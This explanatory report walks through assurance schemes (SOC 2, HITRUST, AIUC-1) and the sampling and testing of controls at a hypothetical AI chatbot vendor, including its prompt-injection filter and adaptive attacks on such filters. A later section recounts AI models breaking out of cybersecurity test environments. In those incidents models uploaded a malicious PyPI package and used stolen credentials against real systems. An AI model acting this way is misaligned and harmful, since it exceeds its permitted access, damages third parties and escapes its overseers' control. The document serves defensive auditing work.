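Each of the Trust Services Criteria comes with "points of focus", which are features that a control meeting the criterion would often have. When the AICPA last revised its guidance, it changed the points of focus but not the criteria (EY, 2022). *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the new proposal would reorganise the criteria, combine those that overlap, remove some, and add requirements in areas that need more attention. KPMG expects the result to be a set designed specifically for SOC 2 and for SOC 3, the shorter report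 that companies can give to the public.

The draft adds points of focus on AI, covering governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data management, and the risks of automated decisions. The point on prompt manipulation would give Pellworth's accountant an explicit reason to ask about control C. But a company can meet a criterion without satisfying every point of focus under it, so Pellworth could still receive a favourable report without a filter if the accountant accepted that its other controls were enough.

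The AICPA is taking comments on the new criteria until 15 January 2027. If it approves them, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though firms can adopt them earlier. For a while, two SOC 2 reports from the same month may follow different editions, so a buyer should check which edition the accountant used.

The second proposal would update the description criteria (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). These criteria govern what a company tells readers about its system, so changing them would not require Pellworth to run any new control. The change could still help AI buyers a good deal if the final text required companies to name their model versions, the supplier of the base model, and where they store weights.

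The AICPA has also joined with AIUC on an offering announced in October 2026. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. It therefore adds AIUC-1's agent-specific controls and tests to an accountant's opinion on the company's wider controls. For Pellworth, the SOC 2 part could cover control A and the AIUC-1 part could test control C.

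*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two partners call their combined review the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. That description is generous, and both organisations have an interest in the review's success. A combined review can still miss a great deal if the vendor chooses a narrow scope.

### How a narrow scope leaves out control A

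Pellworth keeps its model weights in two places. One copy is in production, the environment that serves customers, where only the program that runs the chatbot can read it. The master copy is in the training environment, where engineers fine-tune new versions. Forty employee accounts can open the master copy, and the manager reviews those accounts each quarter under control A.

Suppose that Pellworth asks for a SOC 2 Type 2 report on "the Pellworth customer-support service in its production environment", which is the environment customers use. The accountant tests access to the weights there, finds that only the chatbot program can read them, and records no exceptions. The approvals under control B and the filter under control C also pass.

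Meanwhile, in the training environment, the manager has skipped two of the year's four access reviews, and seven of the 40 accounts belong to people who have left the company. Any of these people could copy the weights, including any traces of old customer conversations in them. The accountant has made no mistake and the report is accurate, but it does not mention control A, and a reader who doesn't know that a training environment exists has little reason to notice the omission.

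To include control A, Pellworth could describe the scope as "the fine-tuning, release and operation of the customer-support chatbot, including all stored copies of its model weights". The accountant would then have a good chance of finding the missed reviews.

A company has similar freedom under other schemes. HITRUST asks which of the platforms in the assessment have AI features, and the company ticks the ones it wants to include. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", and the vendor decides what counts as an agent and which one to certify. A vendor with one chatbot that answers questions and another that issues refunds could certify only the first, although the second can do more damage.

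The choice of criteria can make it harder to leave some things out of scope. HITRUST counts the tools used to create and deploy a model as part of the AI platform, and one of its requirements covers access to the engineering environment. Pellworth would probably find it harder to leave its training environment out of a HITRUST assessment than out of a SOC 2 report.

The scope needs to specify model versions as carefully as systems. If two banks still use last year's model on separate servers, an assessment that covers only the current service provides no information about the model they use.

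Pellworth releases an update every six weeks but has AIUC-1 tests only every three months, so it could release two new versions before the next round of tests. A SOC 2 report on a full year or an ISO certificate can cover how Pellworth approves every update, but neither shows how well version nine resists an attack. A buyer who cares about that needs the version number and date of the latest test.

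### The cloud host and the supplier of the base model

Pellworth rents its servers from a cloud host, so some of its security depends on what the host does. A SOC 2 report can handle this in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the accountant also examines the relevant controls at the host. Under the carve-out method, the report names the host's services and the kinds of controls Pellworth expects the host to run, but the accountant does not test those controls.

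The carve-out is usually the practical choice, because a large cloud company has little reason to let one small customer's accountant into its data centres. But the bank then needs a report from the host as well. Suppose Pellworth assumes that the host wipes old disks before throwing them away. If the host's report leaves out disk disposal, or covers a different region from the one Pellworth uses, nobody has checked whether discarded disks still hold copies of the weights.

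HITRUST allows carve-outs in e1 and i1 assessments but forbids them in r2, so the choice between ai1 and ai2 also determines whether Pellworth can leave its suppliers' work out. To avoid testing everything again, a company can "inherit" results from a supplier that has its own HITRUST assessment and takes part in the inheritance programme. Of the 44 AI requirements, a company can inherit four in full and 21 in part. Pellworth has to meet the other 19 (43%) entirely by itself, including the requirement to assign its own staff to be responsible for AI.

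The supplier of the base model is a harder case because it only published a file that Pellworth downloaded. It provides no continuing service to carve out, and Pellworth cannot inherit a HITRUST result from it unless the supplier also runs an AI platform that has been through the programme. Yet if someone poisoned the base model's training data, Pellworth's chatbot may be affected.

The assessor can still test how carefully Pellworth chose and handled the file. HITRUST's requirements include due diligence on AI providers, a review of the model card (the developer's summary of how it made and tested the model), and checks on where AI assets came from and whether anyone has altered them. Pellworth might compare the digital fingerprint of its download with the one the supplier published. A match is good evidence that nobody changed the file after the supplier released it, but it doesn't show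 what the supplier put into the model.

### Choosing among the options

The choice of assessment should start with what the buyer wants to know. A bank that wants to know whether Pellworth manages AI responsibly in general can start with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the bank is worried that former employees can still access the weights, it should ask for a SOC 2 Type 2 report that covers the training environment. A HITRUST certificate would suit a buyer that wants a fixed list of AI security requirements and does not trust suppliers to write their own. Recent attack tests are more useful than any of these for finding out whether a stranger can hijack the chatbot.

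The size of the risk determines how much evidence is enough. A shop that uses the chatbot to answer questions about opening hours may reasonably accept a Type 1 report. A bank whose customers type details of their debts into it should want a full year of evidence, and probably attack tests as well.

Cost rises with the number of systems and schemes. HITRUST charges for the AI report on top of the underlying one, and AIUC-1 requires new tests every quarter. Some of the work overlaps, since the same four access reviews can serve as evidence for both SOC 2 and HITRUST. A narrower scope also saves money, but it can leave out too much to justify the saving. If Pellworth's staff need 30 days to prepare evidence for production and another 10 for the training environment, assessing production alone cuts their preparation by a quarter but leaves out all 40 accounts that can open the master copy.

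The best option may not be ready by the customer's deadline. Suppose a bank asks Pellworth in December 2026 for evidence by the end of March. Fin puts the usual time for AIUC-1 at roughly four to ten weeks, so a project that began on 4 January could finish by 15 March. A Type 1 report as of 31 January might also be ready. A Type 2 report could not be, because even a three-month period that began on 1 January would end on the day of the deadline, and the accountant would still have to finish the tests and write the report.

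In that case the bank could accept the Type 1 report and the attack tests for now, if both have a suitable scope, and require Pellworth by contract to deliver a Type 2 report within, say, 15 months. The contract should specify that this report must cover the training environment. Otherwise Pellworth could meet its obligation with another clean report on production.

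## Testing whether a control is well designed and in place

Suppose the bank insists, and Pellworth's next assessment covers the training environment. The assessor first checks whether each control is well designed and in place. A Type 1 report covers only these two checks.

### From the threat to the working control

Control B, the approval of model updates, is a good one to follow through the usual steps.

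The assessor first establishes what the control is for. The PCAOB suggests that financial auditors look for likely sources of error by asking "what could go wrong?", and the question works just as well for security. At Pellworth, an engineer in a hurry could release an untested model, or someone could swap the file after the tests. The objective is therefore that customers use only a version whose test results an authorised person has read and accepted. If Pellworth's paperwork gives the objective as "responsible management of model updates", the assessor needs a more specific one, because almost any procedure would meet the vague one.

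Next, the assessor reads the description of the control, which should specify who approves an update, what that person looks at, and what happens if the results are bad. A document's title may not reflect its contents. In a worked example from HITRUST, a company's "Mobile Device Policies and Procedures" requires encryption on every device. But the requirement being tested is that the company record its reasons for deciding not to encrypt certain devices and its acceptance of the risk. The document covers neither, and it contains no procedures.

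The assessor then asks whether the control, as described, would meet its objective. Pellworth's procedure looks sound. It requires the head of engineering to read the test report for each new version and sign a release form.

The assessor then does a walkthrough, following one real instance from start to finish with the people who did the work and the records they used. For version nine of the model, the training log shows a finished file on 2 November. The test report is dated 4 November, the signature 5 November and the release 6 November. The assessor also compares the file's digital fingerprint at each stage and finds that the file that went live differs from the one Pellworth tested. An engineer explains that he retrained the model overnight to fix a formatting fault and saw no need to go back to the head of engineering.

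Nobody broke the procedure, because it never tied the signature to a particular file. This is a design fault that someone who only read the procedure could easily have missed. Pellworth can fix it by writing the fingerprint on the release form and setting the release software to reject any other file. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) include a similar check, in which auditors verify that a company digitally signs its model weights, tracks versions and validates the files before deployment.

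Finally, the assessor confirms that the repaired control is in use. The assessor checks the settings of the live release software and asks an engineer to try to release an unapproved file in a test copy with the same settings. If the software blocks the file, the control is in place that day. To determine whether it worked all year, the assessor must take samples from across that period.

### The kinds of evidence and how strong they are

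PCAOB's *AS 1105* defines the kinds of evidence financial auditors use, and assessors of security controls use much the same kinds. NIST's manual for assessing controls, SP 800-53A, updated in August 2025, groups them differently, into three methods: examine, interview and test.

| Kind of evidence | Example for control A | Main weakness | NIST method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry: asking people who should know | Ask the manager how the quarterly review works | People may be mistaken, or may describe the rule instead of what they do | Interview |
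| Observation: watching someone do the work | Watch the manager carry out one review | It covers only that moment, and people may behave differently when watched | Examine |
| Inspection: reading records or settings | Read the last review and the removals that followed | Records can be incomplete | Examine |
| Re-performance: doing the work again independently | Review the same accounts and compare the decisions | It takes longer, and it repeats any gap in the procedure | Usually test |

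The table runs roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest, though a good record can be stronger evidence than a poor re-performance. NIST classes observation as a way to *examine* a control, not to test it. Re-performance also corresponds only loosely to testing. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) defines testing as exercising an activity or mechanism under specified conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one. An assessor who tries to open Pellworth's weights with a former employee's account is therefore testing, but not re-performing control A, because the manager never does this under that control.

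Under the PCAOB's standard, asking a company's own staff is never enough by itself to conclude that a control is effective. A manager may sincerely believe that a review happens because she delegated it two years ago. More interviews add little, since five colleagues who learned about the review from the same written procedure will give the same answer. More generally, the PCAOB says that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality.

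Interviews are still useful because they can help assessors find evidence. NIST's definition of an interview includes discussions that "lead to the location of evidence". For example, an engineer might mention a second way to release models, saving the assessor a lot of searching. Interviews alone can also expose a problem. In HITRUST's example about mobile devices, the assessor asks various employees what to do when encryption isn't reasonable and gets no consistent answer. A system-generated list then shows that only 75 of the company's 100 devices are encrypted, although the policy requires encryption on all of them.

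What an inspection can show depends heavily on which records the assessor examines. Pellworth may keep a signed form for every quarterly review, but the Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents American audit firms, advises that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review was effective. The assessor needs to see which accounts the reviewer questioned, what she found out, and which accounts she removed. Under the PCAOB's rules, evidence that an auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives through someone else, and originals are more reliable than copies. An assessor should therefore watch an administrator export the list of accounts, if possible, instead of accepting a screenshot by email.

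Re-performance can find mistakes that don't show up in the paperwork. Suppose the manager reviewed 40 accounts in October and removed three. The assessor reviews the same 40 accounts again, using the staff list for that date, and concludes that five should have been removed. The form was complete and the signature was genuine, but two people kept access they no longer needed.

### What an assessor asks about an AI control

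The Cloud Security Alliance wrote its guidelines for companies that develop base or fine-tuned models, so much of the material fits Pellworth. For a control over model updates, an auditor would begin with a complete list of the models the company developed or changed during the audit period, and check it against the training logs and the release system. If Pellworth's register contains eight versions and its release log contains nine, the auditor would first examine the version missing from the register.

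The auditor then picks some models from the list and looks for evidence about each. The Cloud Security Alliance wants auditors to confirm that adversarial testing took place before release, that documents describe what changed since the previous version, and that approvals are documented and depend on a person's role. Pellworth's original form for version nine would have passed the last check, but comparing the fingerprints exposed the problem.

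To test an access control, the auditor asks whether the company has defined access rules by role and whether its systems enforce them. A section on caches, the temporary copies that make a service faster, adds questions about who must prove their identity before reading the weights, whether the company also checks the identity of its internal programs, and whether anyone would notice an unusual pattern of access. An assessor who asked Pellworth only about employees would miss the question about internal programs.

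Many items in the guidelines begin with "verify" and leave the method to the auditor. One auditor might verify that approvals depend on a person's role by reading the policy, and another by trying to approve a release from a junior engineer's account. The longer items specify a sequence of steps, starting with interviews, then a full list of systems, a check that the list is complete, and finally the inspection of a sample. Ross and Pillitteri leave assessors similar freedom. Their procedures, derived from SP 800-53A, list things to examine, people to interview and mechanisms to test, but set no minimum number for any of them. A customer who hears that an assessor "followed NIST" should still ask which methods the assessor used for the most important controls.

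### Control A with two different faults

In the first version of control A, Pellworth has written an excellent procedure. Every quarter, a manager exports a list of every account, human or automated, that can read any stored copy of the weights. She compares it with the current staff list and a register of approved programs, removes access that is no longer needed within two working days, and records the reason for each decision.

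The assessor finds nothing wrong with the design and asks to walk through the latest review. The manager has a calendar reminder and a blank form, but no exported list and no record of any decision. The system log shows that nobody has removed an account since January, and the seven former employees still have access. The assessor concludes that the control is well designed but that Pellworth has not implemented it.

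This failure is serious but easy to fix. The manager could do her first review that afternoon and remove the seven accounts, and the assessor could then confirm that the control is in use. A report covering the past year would still have to reflect that no reviews took place before then.

In the second version, the manager completes all four reviews on time and makes the right decision about every account on her list. But the list covers only employees. It omits 12 service accounts, which belong to programs and can also read the weights. One belongs to a backup program that Pellworth stopped using in the spring, and its password is still in an old script that dozens of people can open.

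An assessor testing the operation of this control could check all 160 decisions from four reviews of 40 accounts and find no errors. He would still learn nothing about the 12 service accounts, because the manager never made a decision about them. If he drew ten accounts at random from all 52 that can read the weights, he would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one service account. If he drew from the manager's list, he would have no chance of picking one, even if he checked all 40 accounts. Re-performing the reviews wouldn't help either if he started from the same list.

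To find the fault, the assessor can compare the manager's list of 40 with a list generated by the storage system itself, which shows all 52 accounts with permission to read the weights. The PCAOB requires something similar of financial auditors, who must test whether information from the company is accurate and complete, or test the controls that make it so. The NIST procedures also point to the gap, because they require an assessor to determine whether access is limited to what is necessary for users "or processes acting on behalf of users" (Ross and Pillitteri), and a backup program is such a process.

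Pellworth can fix the second version only by changing the control. Suppose it adds service accounts to the list on 1 December. The four earlier reviews are still good evidence that someone checked the employees' access, but evidence about the new control starts only in December. The fault would matter less if another control already covered the service accounts, for example if the storage system cancelled their access every 30 days unless an engineer renewed it. The assessor would then have to test that control too before concluding that the two together meet the objective.

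### Test environments that were open to the internet

In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, discovered that a control of this kind was not in place. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well the model can attack computer systems by asking it to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. The test environment should have no internet connection, so that the model cannot attack anyone real.

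*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which this protection was missing. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The earliest incident was in January 2026, but Anthropic began looking for such cases only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment.

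An outside firm, Irregular, had built the environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither knew that the connection was open. An assessor who relied on interviews would have heard from both, in good faith, that the environments were sealed. The written instructions to the models would have seemed to confirm this, but they only described the control and didn't show that it was in place.

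A simple test would probably have found the problem. Someone could have logged in to the machine the model was going to use and tried to open an outside website, which would have loaded when it should have been blocked. Reading the network settings might also have worked, if the assessor had looked at every route out. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that would have helped find the problem sooner.

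The test can find the fault only if it is run on a machine that has it, and many assessments would not have included one. The environments belonged to a supplier, so an assessment limited to Anthropic's own systems would have left them out. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors assessing isolation to include model evaluation environments in their list and to review the controls on network access. But an auditor who tested only a few environments might have picked ones without the fault.

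The open connection was a fault of implementation, since the environment was meant to be sealed, but the design was also at fault. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had needed others, including a process for verifying that an environment was sealed. An assessor who asked in January what could go wrong would have thought of a wrong setting fairly quickly, and could then have asked who would notice it. That question might have exposed the design fault even if every environment had been sealed on the day of the visit.

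Anthropic now wants its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment that may be false.

Anthropic's first search for incidents was incomplete, like the review that left out service accounts. It covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set that also had internet access, and one of those runs contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It also regrets relying too much on the models' written reasoning, which is a form of inquiry. In July it reported that the models believed they were in a simulation, largely because they said so in that reasoning. By September it thought their reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, despite considerable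 evidence against it, and that the models had also been reckless.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate. Checking the connection would not have been enough in OpenAI's case, where the environment was sealed and the models got out through an unknown software flaw. An assessor who tried to open a website from inside would have been blocked, as intended, and might have passed the control. To find that kind of weakness, somebody has to try to break out. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model itself attempt this before an evaluation, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.

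## Testing whether a control worked throughout the period

When the assessor tried to release an unapproved file at Pellworth, the software blocked it. That result covers only one day, which is not enough for a SOC 2 Type 2 report or for HITRUST, which requires evidence from at least 90 days. The assessor can't observe what Pellworth's staff did in March, so the evidence has to come from their records, and the assessor usually reads only some of those.

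### From a list of occurrences to a conclusion

The assessor starts by deciding what counts as one occurrence of the control. Auditors call this the sampling unit, and HUD OIG (2024), the inspector general of the US housing department, requires them to write it down. For control A, the unit could be a quarterly review or a decision about a single account. If the manager skipped two of the four reviews, as in the earlier example of the training environment, the two she completed would still contain 80 decisions. An assessor who sampled only from those decisions could find every one correct and never notice the missing reviews. It is safer to start with the reviews that should have taken place and then check some of the decisions within each.

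The population is all the occurrences in the period. HITRUST requires a population to be homogeneous, meaning that every item went through the same process. For instance, an assessor can combine changes from two ticketing systems after confirming that both use the same approvals under the same person. HUD OIG similarly treats each site of a multi-site organisation as a separate population if its controls differ significantly. If Pellworth had a second team that released models under its own procedure, a sample from the first team would provide no evidence about the second.

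The assessor must also confirm that the list of occurrences is complete. HUD's audit guide suggests reconciling it with other records. HITRUST gives the example of checking whether a company's computers have antivirus software. An assessor who picks computers from the antivirus program's console will never find one without it. Pellworth's folder of signed release forms would likewise omit any release without a signed form, so the list for control B should come from the release software. For control A, the assessor can build the list from the calendar, since there should be one review per quarter whether or not anyone carried it out.

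The assessor then draws the sample. HITRUST accepts random selection, systematic selection (every tenth item, for example) and haphazard selection, in which the assessor picks items without a fixed method. It classes all three as probability sampling, but haphazard selection doesn't strictly qualify because nobody can calculate a given item's chance of being picked. Assessors may also avoid files that are awkward to open.

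When HITRUST assessors sample from a current list, such as today's user accounts, they aren't allowed to tell the company which items they picked until fieldwork (the actual testing) begins. This gives the company less time to fix those items before they are tested.

The assessor then checks each item for the same features. For a model approval, the assessor might check that the head of engineering signed the form after the test report and before the release, and that the fingerprint on the form matches the file that went live. HITRUST requires a sheet that lets someone else repeat the work. It shows where the population came from, its size and dates, how the assessor chose the sample, and the result for each feature of each item.

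Any item that fails is called an exception. The assessor should decide what counts as a failure before testing, because afterwards they may be tempted to excuse something like a signature that came a day late.

### How many occurrences to test, and over what period

Many schemes let the assessor decide the sample size, but HITRUST publishes minimums. The table shows the minimums for manual controls with a fixed frequency, from HITRUST's scoring rubric (2023). The last two columns are calculations that assume the assessor picks at random from a full year.

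| How often the control runs | Times a year | Minimum sample | Chance of missing a single failure | Chance of finding no failure if a quarter of occurrences failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 365 | 25 days | 93% | Under 0.1% |
| Weekly | 52 | 5 weeks | 90% | 22% |
| Monthly | 12 | 2 months | 83% | 55% |
| Quarterly | 4 | 2 quarters | 50% | 50% |

The minimum sample for daily controls is good for finding a control that fails often, but not one that failed once. The minimum for monthly controls is much weaker. A company could skip a monthly control in three months out of 12 and still have a better than even chance of a clean result.

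The assessor tests both occurrences of a control that runs twice a year, and the most recent occurrence of an annual control. For a manual control with no fixed frequency, the assessor tests 25 occurrences if it ran at least 250 times, 10% of the occurrences if it ran between 50 and 249 times, and at least three if it ran fewer than 50 times. Control B is in the last group because Pellworth releases versions when they are ready, and it released nine in the year. An automated control may need only one test.

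These numbers come from version 4.1 of the rubric. According to *HITRUST scoring 101*, a guide from the American accounting firm Wipfli, HITRUST did not change its rubrics in version 11.5.0 of its framework. HITRUST's 2026 handbook still refers assessors to the rubric for minimum sample sizes.

The handbook tightened the rules on the period an assessor can sample from. The older wording in HITRUST's *Population & Sampling* let an assessor use any period of at least 90 days that began no more than a year before fieldwork. A company whose assessor started in July 2026 could therefore rely mostly on evidence from one good quarter the previous summer. The 90 days now have to be consecutive, and if they ended more than 180 days before fieldwork, the assessor has to cover at least 180 days. If the population includes no date within fieldwork, the assessor must also test one item from a more recent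 date.

A new or repaired control must run for 90 consecutive days before a HITRUST assessor can test it, and new policies and procedures must be in place for 60. Pellworth added service accounts to control A on 1 December, so the assessor can't test the repaired version until 1 March. Before then the assessor has to score the old version, and HITRUST gives no partial credit for a repair that has run for 80 days. Pellworth wouldn't have to wait if a supplier ran the control and could show that it had already worked for other customers for 90 days.

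The waiting period prevents a company from installing a control the week before the assessor arrives, but it produces little evidence about controls that rarely run, such as A and B.

Sometimes an assessor has nothing to sample. If Pellworth released no models in the year before fieldwork, a HITRUST assessor who confirmed this from the system's log could still give control B the full score for implementation, even though nobody had seen the control in use for a year.

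### What a sample with no exceptions can miss

If a control fails in a share *p* of a large number of occurrences, and an assessor samples *n* of them at random, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a daily control that fails 5% of the time, an assessor who samples 25 days has about a 28% chance (0.95^25) of finding no failures.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a sample contains no exceptions. Setting (1 − *p*)^25 equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 11%. An assessor who finds no exceptions in 25 days can therefore be 95% confident that the control failed on no more than about 11% of days, or 41 days in a full year. The assessor would need 59 items without an exception to lower that limit to 5%, and about 300 to lower it to 1%.

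The control may well have worked every day, and the assessor has other evidence too, such as the walkthrough. But the sample alone can't rule out failures on 41 days, a rate that many customers would find alarming.

The calculation assumes that the assessor selects days at random from the whole period. If all the failures happened in August, when the manager was on holiday, an assessor who checked 25 consecutive days from May would miss them, as would one who checked 50 days from May and June.

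Pellworth's manual controls run so rarely that it is easier to count the possible samples. An assessor who tests two of the four quarterly reviews under control A can choose from six pairs. If the manager skipped one review, three of the six pairs leave it out, so the assessor has a 50% chance of missing it. If she skipped two, only one pair leaves out both, and the chance falls to 17%.

For control B, the minimum sample is three of the nine approvals. If one version went live without approval, the assessor would have a 67% chance of missing it. The chance of missing them all would be 42% with two unapproved versions and 24% with three, a third of the year's releases.

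Sampling risk is easy to remove for controls like these, because the assessor can inspect all four reviews and all nine approvals. HITRUST allows assessors to test more than the minimum, and a bank that cares about these two controls can ask Pellworth to arrange it.

### When the sample contains an exception

One exception in 25 items is a failure rate of 4% in the sample, but it raises the 95% upper limit on the true rate from about 11% with no exceptions to about 18%. The assessor might then draw another 25 items, and if those are all clean, the limit for the combined 50 is about 9%. This is reasonable if the assessor planned from the start to extend the sample after one exception. It is not reasonable to keep adding items until the percentage looks acceptable, because that will eventually produce a passing result.

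The assessor has to consider the cause of an exception as well as the failure rate, because under the PCAOB's *AS 2201* a control can be effective without working every time. If the head of engineering was ill and signed a release form a day late, after a qualified deputy had read the test results, the exception may have no wider significance. But an engineer who found a way around the release software for one version could use it again, so that one exception could undermine control B even if the other eight releases went through properly. The assessor would need to search the log for other releases by the same route and find out whether anyone at Pellworth had noticed.

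HITRUST requires every exception to affect the result, usually by lowering the score, but a company can still obtain a certificate with a few gaps.

HITRUST has also published a rule for how much to retest when a company renews an i1 certificate after its first year. The company may qualify for a shorter assessment that retests only 60 of its requirements. If scores have dropped on no more than two, the assessor can stop there. If three or four have dropped, the assessor can test another 60, and if five or more have dropped, the assessor must test all the requirements. If a company with 180 requirements had slipped on nine, a random 60 would include two or fewer of those nine about 37% of the time. The real chance may be lower, because HITRUST makes assessors include any requirement that needed a corrective plan the year before. HITRUST doesn't allow the shorter assessment for sets of 60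 requirements or fewer, which rules out its AI security requirements.

### A filter that is itself a model

A sample of days is a poor way to test Control C, which runs on every message. In the earlier example, an engineer switched the filter off for nine days in March. A random sample of 25 days from the year would miss all nine about 52% of the time. The assessor could instead read the complete history of changes to the filter's settings, if engineers can't edit that history, or compare the number of messages that arrived each day with the number that passed through the filter. Either check would cover the whole year, but it wouldn't show how many attacks the filter stopped.

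For automated controls in general, HITRUST lets an assessor test a single item. The assessor must also confirm that the result agrees with the control's settings, and must test each system on which the control runs. In HITRUST's example of a password complexity rule, the assessor looks at the setting and then checks that one user can't choose a password that breaks the rule. One attempt is enough because software that rejects one password for having no digit will reject every other password without a digit until someone changes the setting.

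Pellworth's filter is an AI model, so this reasoning doesn't apply to it. Such a filter typically scores each message on how suspicious it looks and blocks those above a threshold. Two messages with the same purpose but different wording can fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and the assessor can't tell from the settings which messages will be blocked.

Suppose the filter stops 97% of hijacking attempts. It would pass a single test 97% of the time, and the assessor would probably report that it worked. A filter that stopped only 60% would also pass more often than not. Even the better filter might not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Limits on how often one user can try are therefore part of the same defence, and the assessor should test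 the filter and the limits together.

More attempts give a more precise estimate of the filter's failure rate. If the assessor makes 300 attempts and the filter stops them all, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. If nine get through, the estimate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4% to 5.6%. Someone has to decide what failure rate is acceptable, and that decision is more credible if it is made before the test.

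These limits apply only to attempts like those in the test, and 300 attempts may be less varied than they appear. Suppose a tester writes ten messages and makes 30 copies of each with different names and punctuation. If the filter treats all the copies alike, the test amounts to ten attempts, and the limit is 26% instead of 1%.

A fair test also includes ordinary messages, because a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack. If customers send Pellworth's chatbot 5,000 innocent messages a day and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, 50 messages a day go unanswered. AIUC attached the full text of its AIUC-1 standard, which covers such filters, to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 response to a Financial Stability Board consultation. The standard calls for an automated filter with thresholds that reflect the type and severity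 of the risk, but it lists measuring how often the filter wrongly blocks or admits a message only as something a company "may" do.

### Fixed tests and testers who adapt

Many tests of filters use a fixed list of hostile messages, so Pellworth can run the same list on every version and compare the results. But the developer may have trained the filter on similar messages. The list also stays the same however the filter responds, while a human tester or a program built for the purpose can change each attempt based on which earlier ones failed.

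*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences for language models, including filters. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. But when the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Human testers in an accompanying competition did even better.

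Pellworth shouldn't conclude that 90% of real attempts will get past its filter. The researchers were experts with time to work on each defence, while many attackers just reuse wording found online, and a fixed list is a fair test of how well the filter stops them. But if the assessor reports only that the filter stopped all 300 messages on a list, the bank learns very little about how well it would stop a capable person who spent a week trying to get past it.

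The formulas above don't apply to adaptive tests, because each attempt depends on what the tester learned from the last one. Reporting the testers' effort is more useful, as in "Two experienced testers failed to hijack version nine in 40 hours." The bank can compare that with the effort its own attackers might make. The report should also include what the testers knew about the filter, because someone who can see its scores will find weaknesses faster than someone who can't.

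### What a model update does to earlier results

Pellworth released nine versions during the year, which affect the earlier evidence for each control differently. The head of engineering's approvals under control B can form one population across versions as long as the procedure stays the same. Control C is more difficult because a new version of the filter may respond differently to any message. Even if the filter stays the same, a new version of the chatbot may obey a hostile message that the filter lets through and the old version would have ignored. By the logic of HITRUST's rule on homogeneous populations, the assessor should treat each combination of filter and chatbot versions as a separate population.

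Suppose the assessor spread 300 attempts evenly over the nine versions and none succeeded. Pooled together, the attempts give an upper limit of about 1% on the success rate. Pooling would be fair if all nine versions behaved alike, but nobody can know that without testing them. Each version faced only about 33 attempts, so the limit is about 9% for each, including the latest version, which is the only one customers are using.

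AIUC recommends that banks reassess an AI system when its model, system prompt, guardrails, tools, permissions or data sources change, and also when the threats it faces change. Pellworth's January test results went out of date in August, when attackers found a wording that the filter didn't recognise, even though Pellworth had changed nothing.

AIUC generally prefers targeted retesting to a complete new assessment, if the company can show which parts the change did not affect. Showing this is easy enough when Pellworth moves a log file to another server. It is much harder after fine-tuning, because new weights can alter any of the chatbot's answers.

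HITRUST lists a change of AI model as a potential "significant change", which a certified company has to report. The company and HITRUST then decide what the assessor needs to test. At the one-year check on an r2 certificate, the assessor must ask management whether there have been any such changes. The word "potential" makes it unclear whether a routine update every six weeks counts, so Pellworth would do well to ask HITRUST in advance.

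Pellworth could sensibly run the fixed list on every version before release and make the result part of the approval under control B. Adaptive testers could return every quarter and after any large change. The assessor could then check, for all nine releases, whether Pellworth had run the list, what the results were, and whether the head of engineering had approved a version that did worse than the one before.

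### What AIUC-1 and Coalfire offer

AIUC-1 deals with changing models through quarterly tests. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), before the first certificate AIUC looks for gaps, works with the company to close them, and runs the technical tests. Finally, an outside auditor carries out the audit. The first tests examine the system after it has been repaired, so they provide no evidence about the previous year. Only the quarterly tests that follow build a record over time.

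For tests of resistance to attack, AIUC wants companies to list the risks, test against them in several ways, keep secure records of each test case and outcome, and assign an owner and a deadline to each fix. For some other tests, it asks for records of the testers' qualifications and independence. Its published requirements don't set a minimum number of attempts or a pass mark for any of these tests.

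Sensiba refers to thousands of adversarial prompts, far more than the single test an assessor might otherwise run, but the prompts have to cover several risks, of which Schellman names five. If AIUC divided 3,000 prompts equally among those five, each risk would get 600. If the agent failed none of them, the upper limit on its failure rate for each risk would be about 0.5%, for prompts like those AIUC used. Without a published pass mark, a buyer can't tell from the certificate alone whether the agent failed none of the 600 prompts or 20 of them.

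The AIUC standard contains few numbers, but it gives an update that changes test performance by 10%, up or down, as an example of one that should need formal approval. This margin is wide for a filter. If a new version stopped 88% of attempts where the old one stopped 97%, it would let through four times as many and still be within 10%.

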